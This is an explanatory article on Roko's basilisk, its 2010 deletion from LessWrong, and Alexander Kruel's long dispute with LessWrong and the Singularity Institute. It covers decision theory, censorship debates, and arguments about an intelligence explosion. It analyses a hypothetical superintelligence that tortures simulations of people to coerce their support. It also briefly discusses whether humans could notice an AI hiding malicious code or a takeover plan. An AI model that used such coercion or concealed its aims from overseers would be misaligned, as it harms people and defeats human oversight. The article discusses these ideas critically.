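# Alexander Kruel, LessWrong and the deleted Roko's basilisk post

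## What did Roko's post argue, and why was it deleted?

Roko's basilisk is the argument that a very powerful and otherwise benevolent future artificial intelligence could have reason to punish people alive today who foresaw it and did not help to create it. A contributor known as Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the blog in 2009, deleted the post with its comments and banned the topic, and the ban lasted until about 2015. He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute (SIAI), which researched the risks of AI, had close links to LessWrong, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, objected to the deletion, and his public quarrel with the blog and the institute lasted until November 2014.

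### The ideas Roko started from

Roko built the argument from two ideas Yudkowsky had already proposed. The first was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the goal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. CEV was a plan for making a "Friendly AI", the community's name for a superintelligence that people could trust to pursue good ends. The second was timeless decision theory (TDT), a theory of choice in which an agent takes account of others whose decisions are correlated with its own.

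The prisoner's dilemma shows what TDT is for. In the version on LessWrong's wiki page about the basilisk, posted in October 2015, two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular theory among specialists, each player holds the other's move fixed and considers what their own move will cause. Defecting then earns $5 more if the other player cooperates and $1 more if the other defects, so both defect and get $1 each.

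If the other player is an exact copy of the first, both will make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. An agent who understands this cooperates. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) reaches this answer by treating the decision-maker as a computation that may be running in more than one place. The players don't need to communicate. They only need to know how each other reasons, so in principle they could cooperate even if they lived centuries apart.

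The theory was unfinished, though. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the independent sceptics' wiki RationalWiki, points out that Yudkowsky's paper runs to 120 pages and still puts off formally stating the algorithm.

### Alice and Bob

If agents can cooperate across time, it seems they can also threaten each other across time. LessWrong's editors retell Roko's idea with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows his program exactly and is certain that someone will run it one day. The program makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice therefore seems to have a reason to leave the money. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts the blackmailer's behaviour, without any communication between them. RationalWiki traces the phrase to a March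 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, a few months before Roko's, which presented such blackmail as a consequence of TDT.

To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose that Alice's help is worth 10 to Bob, that punishing her lowers his payoff by 1, and that she will help only if a threat persuades her. Bob's payoff then depends on his policy and on what kind of agent Alice is.

| Bob's policy | Alice gives in to threats | Alice ignores threats |
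|---|---|---|
| Punish her if she does not help | 10 | −1 |
| Never punish | 0 | 0 |

If Alice gives in to threats, Bob gains 10 by threatening her and never has to punish anybody. If she ignores threats, he loses 1, so he does better to leave her alone. However, he doesn't have to be certain how she will respond. If p is the chance that she gives in, the threat is worth 10p − (1 − p) to him, which is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Larger prizes and smaller losses from punishing favour the blackmailer, and refusing protects Alice only to the extent that Bob can tell she would refuse.

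By the time Bob exists, Alice has either helped him or not. If she helped, he already has his 10 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. If she didn't, he can no longer get the 10, and punishing her would only take him from 0 to −1. A Bob who follows CDT therefore won't punish her, and Alice, who has read his code, will know that in advance. The blackmail works only if Bob treats his own decision as tied to Alice's prediction of it, much as the copies in the prisoner's dilemma treat their moves as tied together. TDT looked like a theory for agents that reason this way.

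### From Bob to a benevolent AI

Roko's post was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". RationalWiki and Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* both date it to 23 July 2010. The title refers to a post from the day before, *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, in which Roko complained that charity has nothing like the financial system to reward people for doing good efficiently.

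In the new post, an AI pursuing CEV takes Bob's place and the institute's potential donors take Alice's. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because people it could have saved die every day. It cannot cause anything in its own past, but it might have committed itself to punishing everyone who, in Roko's words, "knew about existential risks but who didn't give 100% of their disposable incomes" (existential risks are dangers to humanity's survival). Donors who foresaw this would give more. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit that sort of injustice.

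People who had never heard of the idea would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't foresee it. Those who had thought the argument through would be the most exposed, because they could best predict what the AI would do. The argument was later called a basilisk because reading it was supposed to put the reader in danger. Many of the people the AI would want to punish would be long dead by the time it existed, and RationalWiki's editors explain that it would punish simulations of them instead. That can frighten only someone who believes, as Yudkowsky and many on LessWrong did, that a good enough copy of a person is that person.

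Roko also offered a way out, the "trick" of the title. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so a donor who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If the donor has firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research, they would meet their obligation to donate for the price of a ticket.

Roko wanted the institute to replace CEV with a goal that would rule out threats of torture against people working to reduce the risks. He argued that nobody should build an AI to pursue CEV, because it might torture its own supporters. He was not appealing for money. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) quotes an exchange from the original thread in which a commenter called Gerard remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring an angry mob to the institute's gates than donations.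 Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." RationalWiki's editors and a number of journalists later mistook the post for a recruiting device. The mistake is understandable, because half the post advises donors on how to escape punishment, and when a commenter asked Roko whether he was really following the lottery scheme, he said "sure".

### Why the argument fails

Most LessWrong users who replied rejected the argument, as both Bensinger and LessWrong's wiki editors report. The wiki editors might be expected to say this, but RationalWiki's editors, who are critical of the site, also report that the original comments contained extensive refutations. They add that some readers complained that the post had just made their own punishment more likely.

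The usual objection was that once the AI exists, torturing people over past decisions would waste resources. This objection is conclusive under causal decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded in a 2014 Reddit comment, reproduced on LessWrong's page about the basilisk, that it is not conclusive under timeless decision theory. Anyone who thinks rational agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma has already questioned the reasoning behind this objection.

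In the same comment, Yudkowsky argued that people know too little to be blackmailed this way. Alice was in trouble because she had Bob's source code, but nobody has anything comparable for a superintelligence that doesn't exist. In his judgement, no one on Earth, himself included, could get blackmailed like this even by trying. The AI would also prefer that people believe the threat without its having to use resources to carry it out. Alice therefore needs strong grounds for thinking that Bob isn't bluffing, and a vague picture of some future AI doesn't give her any, or even tell her which AI to fear. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky had noted in the original thread that one could just as reasonably imagine an opposing AI. This lack of knowledge seems the most damaging objection to the basilisk as Roko stated it, because it holds even if TDT is right, though it remains an informal judgement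 about what people can know and hasn't been proved.

Yudkowsky disputed the part about CEV. He argued that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would not be Friendly. That is plausible, but nobody had specified CEV precisely enough to derive what it would permit.

In 2010 Yudkowsky advised accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail, which means being the Alice in the right-hand column of the table above. Researchers at MIRI later worked out cases in which refusing blackmail leaves an agent better off. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who can predict the behavior of an AI that trades on the stock market. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost the researcher and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The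 researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing, so CDT recommends paying. An agent that chooses the best overall policy, and follows it whatever it observes, refuses to pay, and the researcher, foreseeing this, never releases the virus.

Real blackmailers make mistakes, and refusal is the right policy only against one who predicts well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this with numbers in *Functional Decision Theory*, which sets out a successor to TDT. Their blackmailer demands $1,000 and has a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage if the victim does not pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09 percent of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so refusing is still better, even after the letter has arrived. The losses are equal at an error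 rate of 0.1 percent, and above that their ideal agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as a rate at which the agent pays, which by its own arithmetic must be a slip for 0.11.) The blackmailer in both stories also avoids Bob's difficulty, since the virus and the program do their damage automatically once released.

Yudkowsky admitted in 2010 that he could not yet show formally that ignoring blackmail was the right equilibrium. The theory needs "logical counterfactuals", which are statements of what would follow if an agent's algorithm gave a different output. In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no fully satisfactory formalization of these existed. LessWrong's editors wrote that nobody had formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, but that nobody had shown any theory of this family giving in to blackmail either.

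### The deletion

Roko wrote in the post that one person at SIAI, who wanted to stay anonymous, was "severely worried by this, to the point of having terrible nightmares". Yudkowsky quoted the remark at the top of a furious reply, which Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's* (2018) dates to 24 July 2010. He called Roko an idiot and told readers, in capitals, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive.

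That instruction follows from the mechanism. Bob gains nothing from a policy of punishing people who never think about him, so a person who declines to model Bob gives him no reason to adopt one. Yudkowsky then said he was banning the post because he did not want it to give people nightmares or to "give distant superintelligences a motive to follow through on blackmail" against those who had thought about them closely enough. He immediately added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them that closely knew the necessary detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself.

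A reader could fairly have concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He wrote about how clever one must be to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought", and he gave only a few lines to his defence against it, the policy of refusal. He later said that he had never thought Roko's version was correct and had feared only that some variant might work. Either way, he was treating the post as an information hazard, meaning true or false information that can harm people by being known or spread. The worry about nightmares did not depend on a superintelligence or on the argument having any merit.

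According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours. In the notice he left, he wrote that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He said this alone would justify the shutdown even if, as he hoped, nothing in the discussion was true. He gave no details of the damage. He asked users to drop the subject and announced that he would ban all further comments on it.

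Roko left the site and deleted the rest of his own posts and comments. For some months LessWrong users called his deleted post "the Forbidden Post". The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011 and derives from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that kills people who look at it. A commenter had noticed the likeness before the thread was deleted. The deletion also removed the commenters' rebuttals, and the ban stopped anyone from posting new ones on LessWrong.

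## What was Kruel's case against the ban, and what did he republish?

The argument over the deletion started in LessWrong's open thread for July 2010, where users could raise any subject. Kruel and several other people objected to the deletion. It is uncertain which comments were his, so none can safely be quoted as his, but together they show the opponents' original case against the ban. The available evidence does not show that Kruel ever republished Roko's post, though other people did.

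### The objections of July 2010

One user defended the deletion by arguing that the potential harm was so great that a post was almost certainly not worth it if it raised the chance of an AI going wrong by even a trillionth of a percent. An opponent replied that nobody could estimate such a probability, or even say whether the post made disaster more or less likely. The opponent added that the deletion itself might have raised the risk, because deleting posts made the community look like "a bunch of paranoid nutjobs", which would hinder its work on safe AI.

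Arithmetic helps explain why people found this defence alarming. A trillionth of a percent is 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplied by the roughly 6.8 billion people alive in 2010, it gives an expected loss of about 0.00007 of a life, which hardly justifies deleting anything. But people who worry about extinction usually count future lives too, and RationalWiki's article quotes a comment from Roko's original thread that put 10⁵⁰ lives at stake. With that figure, the same probability gives an expected loss of 10³⁶ lives, and almost any act that removed the risk would look justified. One commenter parodied this reasoning by imagining people who excused a punch in the face, and then mass killing, on the grounds that the victims might have increased the chance of an AI going wrong. The objection is a good one, because this defence would excuse far too much, though the deletion could still have been right for some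 other reason.

Another user suggested that a post's possible harm would probably be about as large, on average, as its possible good. A critic replied that a post containing designs for a hostile AI would do far more harm than an ordinary good post does good. That is true, but Roko's post contained no such designs. The user who made the suggestion also thought that deletion was less necessary on a site with voting, because readers downvote bad posts, so fewer people see them.

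Other objections were about the people who deleted the post. One commenter asked what they would do about an imminent and tangible danger if a thought experiment was enough to make them remove a post and tell everyone not to look for it. Another user, who also opposed the deletion, replied that it didn't suggest that anyone would kill for the cause. This user would want a real basilisk taken down too, such as a joke that made people die laughing. The commenter then asked why people who act on small probabilities wouldn't think it right to bomb Google if Yudkowsky became reasonably sure that it was about to release a rogue AI. But the same commenter admitted that an earlier remark about Yudkowsky being a bigger risk than hostile AI was nonsense meant to provoke a response.

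Removing a blog post is weak evidence that someone would bomb a company. The worry is stronger as a question about how far the reasoning goes, and nobody in the exchange gave a rule for where it stops.

The commenter also asked whether Yudkowsky was now "THE master" who would decide what was reasonable to say in public. Some users were content to let him. One took his word that the post was dangerous because he knew far more about AI. Another thought that the people who had read it must agree with him, because otherwise LessWrong would look like Digg, a news site whose users rebelled in 2007 by reposting a leaked encryption key faster than the staff could remove it. At least one person who had read the post called it dangerous, but the deletion had also removed the replies, so people who hadn't read it had to choose whom to trust without seeing the argument. The deletion also left gaps in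 the site's record. Users had complained that Roko did this by deleting his own contributions, and an angry commenter pointed out that the complaint applied equally to Yudkowsky.

### Who kept copies?

One commenter in the July thread, who had not yet read Roko's post, claimed to have a backup of everything Roko had posted and of the rest of LessWrong, including comments that Yudkowsky had deleted. The comment doesn't show that anyone published these copies, and it includes no address where others could read them.

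RationalWiki's article credits only one text to Kruel, *How to defeat Roko's basilisk and stop worrying*, which it cites in its advice to anxious readers. Its title suggests that it tried to rebut the argument. RationalWiki itself hosted the deleted post. The reference list of Singler's paper includes a RationalWiki page called "Original post" and a screenshot on the same site of Yudkowsky's furious reply. Another copy of the post appeared on the free web host Neocities. RationalWiki's article doesn't say who supplied the material it links to. Kruel could have supplied some of it, but there is no evidence that he did. He removed posts from his own blog in 2014, but nothing shows that they included a copy of Roko's.

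Kruel wanted people to consult the record. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and LessWrong users discussed it in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a thread that the user FiftyTwo opened. When someone there recommended Yudkowsky's explanations to newcomers, Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, advised them to read all of Yudkowsky's comments on the topic in chronological order.

### waitingforgodel's threat

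The most notorious protest against the ban came from another user, waitingforgodel, who explained it in December 2010 in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (karma is a user's score from other users' votes on their posts). Seven weeks earlier, waitingforgodel had threatened to raise existential risk by 0.0001 percent every time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had since deleted something, and waitingforgodel reported carrying out the threat twenty minutes later.

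The threat was to send emails, and perhaps make some phone calls, drawing attention to a law that conservatives would find easy to support and that waitingforgodel believed would make the first powerful AI less likely to be friendly. The post compared this threat to a $100 fine for driving without a seat belt. It argued that blackmail happens once, whereas a law changes what people can expect every time they act, and that waitingforgodel was laying down a law for Yudkowsky just as Yudkowsky had for the forum.

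The figure of 0.0001 percent was meant to offset the reduction in risk that Yudkowsky had claimed for his censorship. When a commenter asked where Yudkowsky had claimed this, waitingforgodel checked saved copies of the deleted post and found that he hadn't. The number came from another user who was trying to work out the implications of reading the post.

Commenters soon put the threat in terms of lives. As a fraction, 0.0001 percent is one in a million, and there were about 6.79 billion people in the world:

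6,790,000,000 × 0.000001 = 6,790 expected deaths

(One user described this as multiplying the population by 0.0001, which drops the percent sign and would give 679,000.) Several people noted that 6,790 was a minimum, since extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. But the figure assumes that waitingforgodel correctly estimated the emails' effect. One commenter thought that a few emails to a blogger would change the risk by 10⁻¹⁵ at most, which makes the expected toll about 0.000007 deaths. That is surely nearer the truth, but people were appalled because waitingforgodel professed to believe the larger number and had acted on it.

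Many of those who rejected the tactic also disliked the censorship. One of them, who had been voting for waitingforgodel's earlier comments, wrote that the usual way to get back at censors is to spread what they censor, "not blow up 2 1⁄2 World Trade Centers". The most careful reply explained that the threat was unlike a seat-belt fine because it was out of all proportion to the deletion of a comment and fell on the whole world instead of the moderator. A single user also had no authority to set a forum's rules, and unlike a legislator or a moderator with members to lose, waitingforgodel answered to nobody. The response was that anyone has a legal right to tell people about a law they might like. This addresses the objection about authority but not the one about proportionality.

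The threat also had little chance of working. In the terms of the earlier example, waitingforgodel was a Bob who had promised to punish an Alice who ignores threats. Yudkowsky thought the only correct response was to ignore the 0.0001 percent, and he did not give in. If the emails had any effect, waitingforgodel had committed to repeatedly increasing existential risk, despite also wanting to reduce it. The defence was that censorship did enough damage for the policy to reduce risk overall, but the other users saw no good evidence for that.

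The July objector had feared that people on Yudkowsky's side might do something terrible because of a probability estimate, but an opponent of the ban announced such a plan in December.

### What readers wanted in December

The thread under waitingforgodel's post became the fullest debate on the ban so far, and some commenters didn't want Roko's post restored. One reader who had never seen it was glad it was gone and resented people who kept raising the subject, because this made coming across it by accident more likely. Another had read it and said it was the only thing they wished they didn't know. Many others who had read it thought it was silly.

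Yudkowsky reminded users in the December thread that the idea had caused severe distress to people with obsessive-compulsive tendencies. He knew of at least two reports of this, and he likened posting the idea to posting a video that sets off epileptic fits. This persuaded some people, including one user who had argued that humans shouldn't get into the habit of refusing to think about supposedly dangerous ideas, but who dropped the complaint about the deletion after being reminded of the harm.

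Still, his account of his motives had changed since the summer. He now wrote that he had deleted the post strictly to protect readers, but hadn't realised then that it could immediately harm unusually vulnerable ones. His July notice had said that the post caused "actual psychological damage". Both statements can be true if reports of distress reached him after he deleted the post but before he wrote the notice. If his later account is right, though, the distress can't have been his original reason for deleting the post, even if it became a good one.

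Users proposed gentler ways to protect vulnerable readers, including a warning at the top of such posts or ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places so that nobody reads a passage by accident. One person thought a label saying "dangerous ideas ahead" would be too tempting and preferred to move the discussion to another site. The ban also contributed to distress. One reader of the original post reported not taking it seriously at first, but becoming distressed after learning that it had been censored and concluding that others on the site must think it a serious matter. The same reader blamed much of the distress on ordinary troubles such as isolation, so it would be wrong to blame the ban for all of it. This report should still count against deleting the post if two reports of harm count in favour of it.

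Users also disagreed about what a moderator is entitled to do. Some pointed out that LessWrong was a private site and that nobody minded when it removed spam. One asked waitingforgodel whether instructions for a nuclear weapon should stay up too. These are fair points against the idea that any deletion is an abuse, but other users wanted to know what the rule was. One had found gaps throughout a thread about academic careers, couldn't tell what had been removed or why, and asked for an explicit policy like those on other forums. The day after waitingforgodel's post, a user called Bongo opened a separate thread asking whether LessWrong should have a public censorship policy.

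Yudkowsky's position left little room for other people's judgement and, if anything, strengthened the July complaint about one man deciding for everyone. He wrote that nobody had a legitimate reason to think about the matter unless they were working directly on the code of an AI about to improve itself explosively. He expected to be one of perhaps two or three people who would have to, and said he needed no help with it. Another participant had suggested that a few people who already knew the idea might work on it now, in case an AI came across it on its own. Somebody told this person that they had totally misunderstood the situation, but didn't explain further.

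### The "no upside" defence

Yudkowsky gave a fuller defence on Reddit in 2014. He argued that Roko's post was close to a class of potentially harmful ideas that could not benefit anyone, so he could want such an idea removed without finding it plausible. A LessWrong user had made much the same case in December 2010, arguing that thinking about the topic would either change nothing or, with a tiny probability, do enormous harm, with no comparable chance of doing enormous good.

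This is a better argument than the one about a trillionth of a percent, because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose the expected harm to each reader is h, however small. If N people read the post when it stays up and M people read it after a deletion, the total harm is Nh in the first case and Mh in the second. Which total is larger doesn't depend on h, so Yudkowsky was right that the probability doesn't matter. But deleting the post then helps only if M is smaller than N, meaning that fewer people read the post after it is deleted than if it had stayed up.

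Yudkowsky's ban almost certainly drew more attention to Roko's post, though nobody can say how many people would have read it if he had left it alone. This is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. A user in the July 2010 thread had already asked what would stop someone from posting Roko's text elsewhere. According to RationalWiki, LessWrong users had often posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas, and readers had downvoted and ignored almost all of them. Without the deletion, Roko's post might well have been ignored too. Instead, discussion soon spread to other sites, and LessWrong's own page about the basilisk acknowledges that the ban backfired.

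The calculation above also makes the ban look better than it should, because it assumes that the harm per reader stays the same. People who found the argument elsewhere didn't see the deleted rebuttals, and couldn't ask about it on the site where people understood it best. RationalWiki's editors began to receive emails from distressed LessWrong readers, and wrote their article partly in response. The deleted replies were useful even if Roko's post wasn't. A user called Jiro argued similarly in the xkcd thread that banning discussion of a topic removes the good information about it and leaves the bad information easier to find.

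The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard", advises that in many cases the best response to one is to carry on as if it did not exist. For Roko's post, this would probably have meant a few critical comments and a low score. That is easier to see in hindsight. A moderator who thinks a post may be hurting people has to decide quickly, and leaving it up does harm if the fear is justified. This partly excuses what Yudkowsky did on the first evening, but it is a much weaker defence of a ban that went on for years after the argument had become public.

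Yudkowsky came to agree that he should not have deleted the post. On Reddit he wrote that he had "very foolishly" shouted at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post, and RationalWiki quotes him as calling the removal "a huge mistake". This admission probably dates from August 2014. Singler dates one of his comments in the Reddit discussion to 4 August, and another citation of the discussion gives 7 August. By November, users in the xkcd thread were crediting him with admitting that he had been wrong to delete the post. Some accounts wrongly date the admission to 2015, probably because Bensinger quoted it in October of that year.

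The ban lasted about a year after the admission. Around the beginning of 2013, Yudkowsky had opened an uncensored Reddit thread, which gave people an approved place to discuss the basilisk outside LessWrong. In November 2014, when a user took the survival of the xkcd thread as a sign that free discussion was now allowed, Yudkowsky replied that he was just too lethargic to delete it. Official policy was still to discuss the subject elsewhere, but in that thread he would allow anything that the moderators of Reddit's xkcd forum would have tolerated under their rule about being nice.

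## How did the quarrel between Kruel and LessWrong grow, and how did it end?

Kruel supported the institute before the deletion. His homepage linked to its site in 2005, and he wrote in 2012 that he had voiced no criticism for years before the Roko affair. After it, he began to ask whether the institute's other claims were any better founded. Over the next four years he moved from asking questions to making arguments, and he began to mix in mockery.

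In August 2010, a few weeks after the deletion, Kruel posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* on LessWrong. He called the case for supporting the institute "a castle in the air", because its probability estimates relied on each other and he could find no data to support them. No outsider had reviewed the reasoning. He asked why, if the danger was so great, people such as the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil weren't using all their influence to warn the public, or at least giving the institute everything they had. He also wondered why AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky weren't worried enough to support it openly. He admitted that he might lack the education to judge, and mentioned in the comments that he donated.

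In a long reply, Yudkowsky told Kruel to read his debate with Hanson about how fast an AI might outstrip everyone else. He thought the lack of peer review proved little, since scientists gain no prestige from working through very long arguments by outsiders. He said donors should handle uncertainty by discounting each cause's expected benefit by the chance that its claims are false, then giving to the cause with the highest remaining benefit.

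Kruel asked for the numbers. If someone told him that a particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, he would want to know how they got that figure, and the answer "do you have better data than me?" would not satisfy him. Another user pointed out that nobody can experiment with destroying the world, so some of the evidence has to be reasoning from known physics. That is true, but Yudkowsky's rule for choosing a cause requires probabilities, and his reply didn't give any.

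Yudkowsky also said that Kruel hadn't read enough to judge, a complaint Kruel faced for years. In 2012 Kruel admitted to a user called Yvain that he had read perhaps 30 posts of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. Yvain was unsure how much this mattered, reasoning that an atheist doesn't have to read every theologian, but that someone who knows no medicine shouldn't argue with a neurosurgeon about technique. Kruel replied with figures from Yvain's survey of LessWrong users, in which 38.5 percent had read at least three quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5 percent named hostile AI as the existential risk they feared most. The figures are weaker evidence than Kruel thought, because a person can rank another danger first and still take AI very seriously.

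### The arguments about an intelligence explosion

Kruel's main target was the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI that could improve itself would get better at doing so and quickly far surpass humanity. In *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, a summary of posts from his blog, he compared intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries nobody can foresee. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also be further away, so an explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery.

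Some invented numbers make the condition clearer. Suppose that an AI's first upgrade takes a year and that every upgrade doubles its working speed. If each upgrade needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 0.75 years and the third about 0.56, and the whole endless series fits into four years:

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

If each upgrade needs three times as much work, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25, and progress keeps slowing down. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the work grows by less or more than a factor of two with each upgrade. Kruel complained that nobody knew which was true, and he did not think the evidence justified saying that the probability of an explosion was easily above 1 percent.

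Some commenters supported him. One noted that designing circuits and managing memory involve problems for which computer scientists know no efficient general method, so self-improvement might soon slow down, though it might still go far enough in practice. In the 2010 thread, another user had given the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. A compiler can optimise itself and use the time saved to optimise itself again, but the gains soon run out. Someone replied that a compiler must preserve what the original program does, a limit that need not apply to an AI.

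Others thought he was overstating people's ignorance. Intelligence seems to have brought increasing returns at least up to the level of a clever human, and an AI that never underwent an intelligence explosion could still be dangerous if it spread across the world's computers. Kruel had also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from only the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017, and a later commenter replied, "We have now." AlphaZero's success counts against his suggestion that machines would struggle to learn such things without human knowledge, though it doesn't settle how hard it is for an AI to redesign itself.

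In March 2012 Kruel argued in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* that the case for donating to the institute was weak because it required several things to be true together. He wrote that an intelligence explosion had to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building a general AI, and that people had to develop such an AI quickly. The institute also had to be able to solve the problem of Friendly AI without making matters worse.

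A user called gwern replied that Kruel was counting the same doubt several times. Anything economically feasible is already physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If the chance of economic feasibility is 80 percent, then the chance that all three conditions hold is also 80 percent. Treating them as independent and multiplying 0.8 by itself three times would give about 51 percent. Gwern added that a sceptic who splits premises finely enough can make any conclusion look as improbable as they like. Another commenter said that some of the premises weren't necessary, since an explosion could happen without being the default, or a thousand years from now.

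Kruel conceded that he had been "simply wrong" about the double-counting. But a different calculation in the post survives the objection. Suppose that hostile AI has a 60 percent chance of destroying humanity and some other danger has a 10 percent chance. If A is the chance that a donor's effort solves the AI problem and B is the chance that the same effort solves the other one, AI is the better cause only when

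0.6 × A > 0.1 × B

If A is less than a sixth of B, meaning the AI problem is more than six times as hard to solve, the money should go toward reducing the smaller danger. So a donor needs some idea of whether the institute can succeed, however frightening the risk is.

Yvain estimated a chance of perhaps 50 percent that hostile AI would seriously damage civilisation in the next few centuries if nobody did much to stop it. He wrote that if an asteroid were as likely to hit the Earth, he would be shouting at people to build deflectors, and that even at 10 percent he would feel he ought to help stop it. Kruel agreed that a probability of 50 percent would justify spending much of the world's resources on the problem, but objected that nobody can turn a lack of evidence either way into a 50 percent chance. This was their main disagreement, and neither had a method for resolving it.

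Kruel and gwern also argued about whether humans would recognize a dangerous AI in time. Kruel reasoned that to preserve its goals, an AI must predict how its improved versions will behave, so its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI's behavior. Gwern pointed to contests in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent to anyone inspecting it. Kruel said that a plan for world domination would involve many actions as well as code. Gwern agreed, but thought that noticing a takeover once it was under way might not help.

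The thread was bad-tempered. Kruel accused gwern of "general dishonesty", complained about how people had voted, and was called a troll by another user.

### Asking the experts

Kruel also asked AI researchers for their views. LessWrong's page on the project, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates it from 2011 to 2013. An earlier page that he created, *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, includes his letter to the researchers, in which he said that he was not a journalist and had no academic post. He asked them when AI would match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how quickly it might then improve itself, and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

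AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, reports in its summary *Kruel AI Interviews* that 37 experts took part. Among the 20 who gave full numerical answers about timing, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070. Most experts seem to have thought extinction implausible. Pat Hayes gave it a probability of zero and called the idea ludicrous, while Peter Gacs put it near 1 percent. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" kept some of them.

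These results undercut anyone who dismissed human-level AI as centuries away, but they also supported Kruel's complaint that people were treating early dates as evidence of danger when the researchers who gave those dates mostly denied it. The sample was small, and experts in building AI are not necessarily experts in forecasting its effects. One interviewee multiplied six rough probabilities and got 0.000045, but pointed out that this covered only one fairly narrow scenario, which was also the difficulty with Kruel's chain of premises.

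Kruel's interviews were his least disputed work. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, publicised two of them in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, and one of his angriest critics later told him not to delete the series.

### The quotations and the 2013 warning

By March 2012 Kruel was also running a blog of quotations from Yudkowsky. He denied that it was meant to give Yudkowsky a bad name. Each quotation had a link to its context, and he asked how he could libel someone by publishing what that person believed to be true. A critic replied that few readers would follow the links, and used the line "I did [...] have sex with that woman" to show how a cut can reverse a quotation's meaning. Another user enjoyed the collection and wished it were longer, but thought one passage needed a note because Yudkowsky had since written a series of posts about how wrong he had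 been. Kruel added a disclaimer.

When the argument resumed in 2014, a commenter accused Kruel of digging up things Yudkowsky had written at 16. Kruel answered that only two of the quotations dated from before 2004, and that he had marked one of those as a view Yudkowsky no longer held. He compared the page to publishing an embarrassing remark by the politician Sarah Palin. Yudkowsky was asking people for money and, in Kruel's view, giving a whole field a bad name, so people had a right to know what he had said. The commenter thought it was more like publishing notes that Palin had passed around at school. He or she especially objected to an old passage in which Yudkowsky sided with the Singularity (the arrival of superhuman intelligence) against humanity, the opposite of what he now believed.

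If Kruel's count was right, the complaint about teenage writings applied to very little of the page. He also had good reason to examine Yudkowsky's judgement, since donors were relying on it. But donors can't learn how good someone's judgement usually is from quotations chosen for their outrageousness, even if every quotation is recent and accurate. Adding dates and notes about changes of mind would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

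Yudkowsky had begun warning people about Kruel. In 2013 Kruel commented on a LessWrong post by Bensinger, who argued that an AI could understand what its makers wanted without caring about it. Yudkowsky wrote, "Warning as before: XiXiDu = Alexander Kruel." One user objected that the other commenters were dealing well with Kruel's arguments, and that publishing a dissenter's name was "at best bad manners and at worst rather crass intimidation".

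Yudkowsky replied that Kruel's LessWrong profile openly gave his name. Yudkowsky said he had only wanted to keep Bensinger from getting discouraged by mistaking "a couple of eternal and irredeemable semitrolls" for typical critics. Bensinger answered that he had known who XiXiDu was, and that he found the dispute useful because it forced him to turn premises he hadn't closely examined into arguments.

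The objector still thought that a private message would have been better, and that a public warning should include an explanation instead of "just providing a name from the enemies list". Another user sensibly suggested telling readers that people had already put similar arguments to Kruel without convincing him. Yudkowsky had a good answer to the charge of exposing Kruel's identity, but a name alone could warn only readers who already knew Kruel's reputation.

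### The settlement of November 2014

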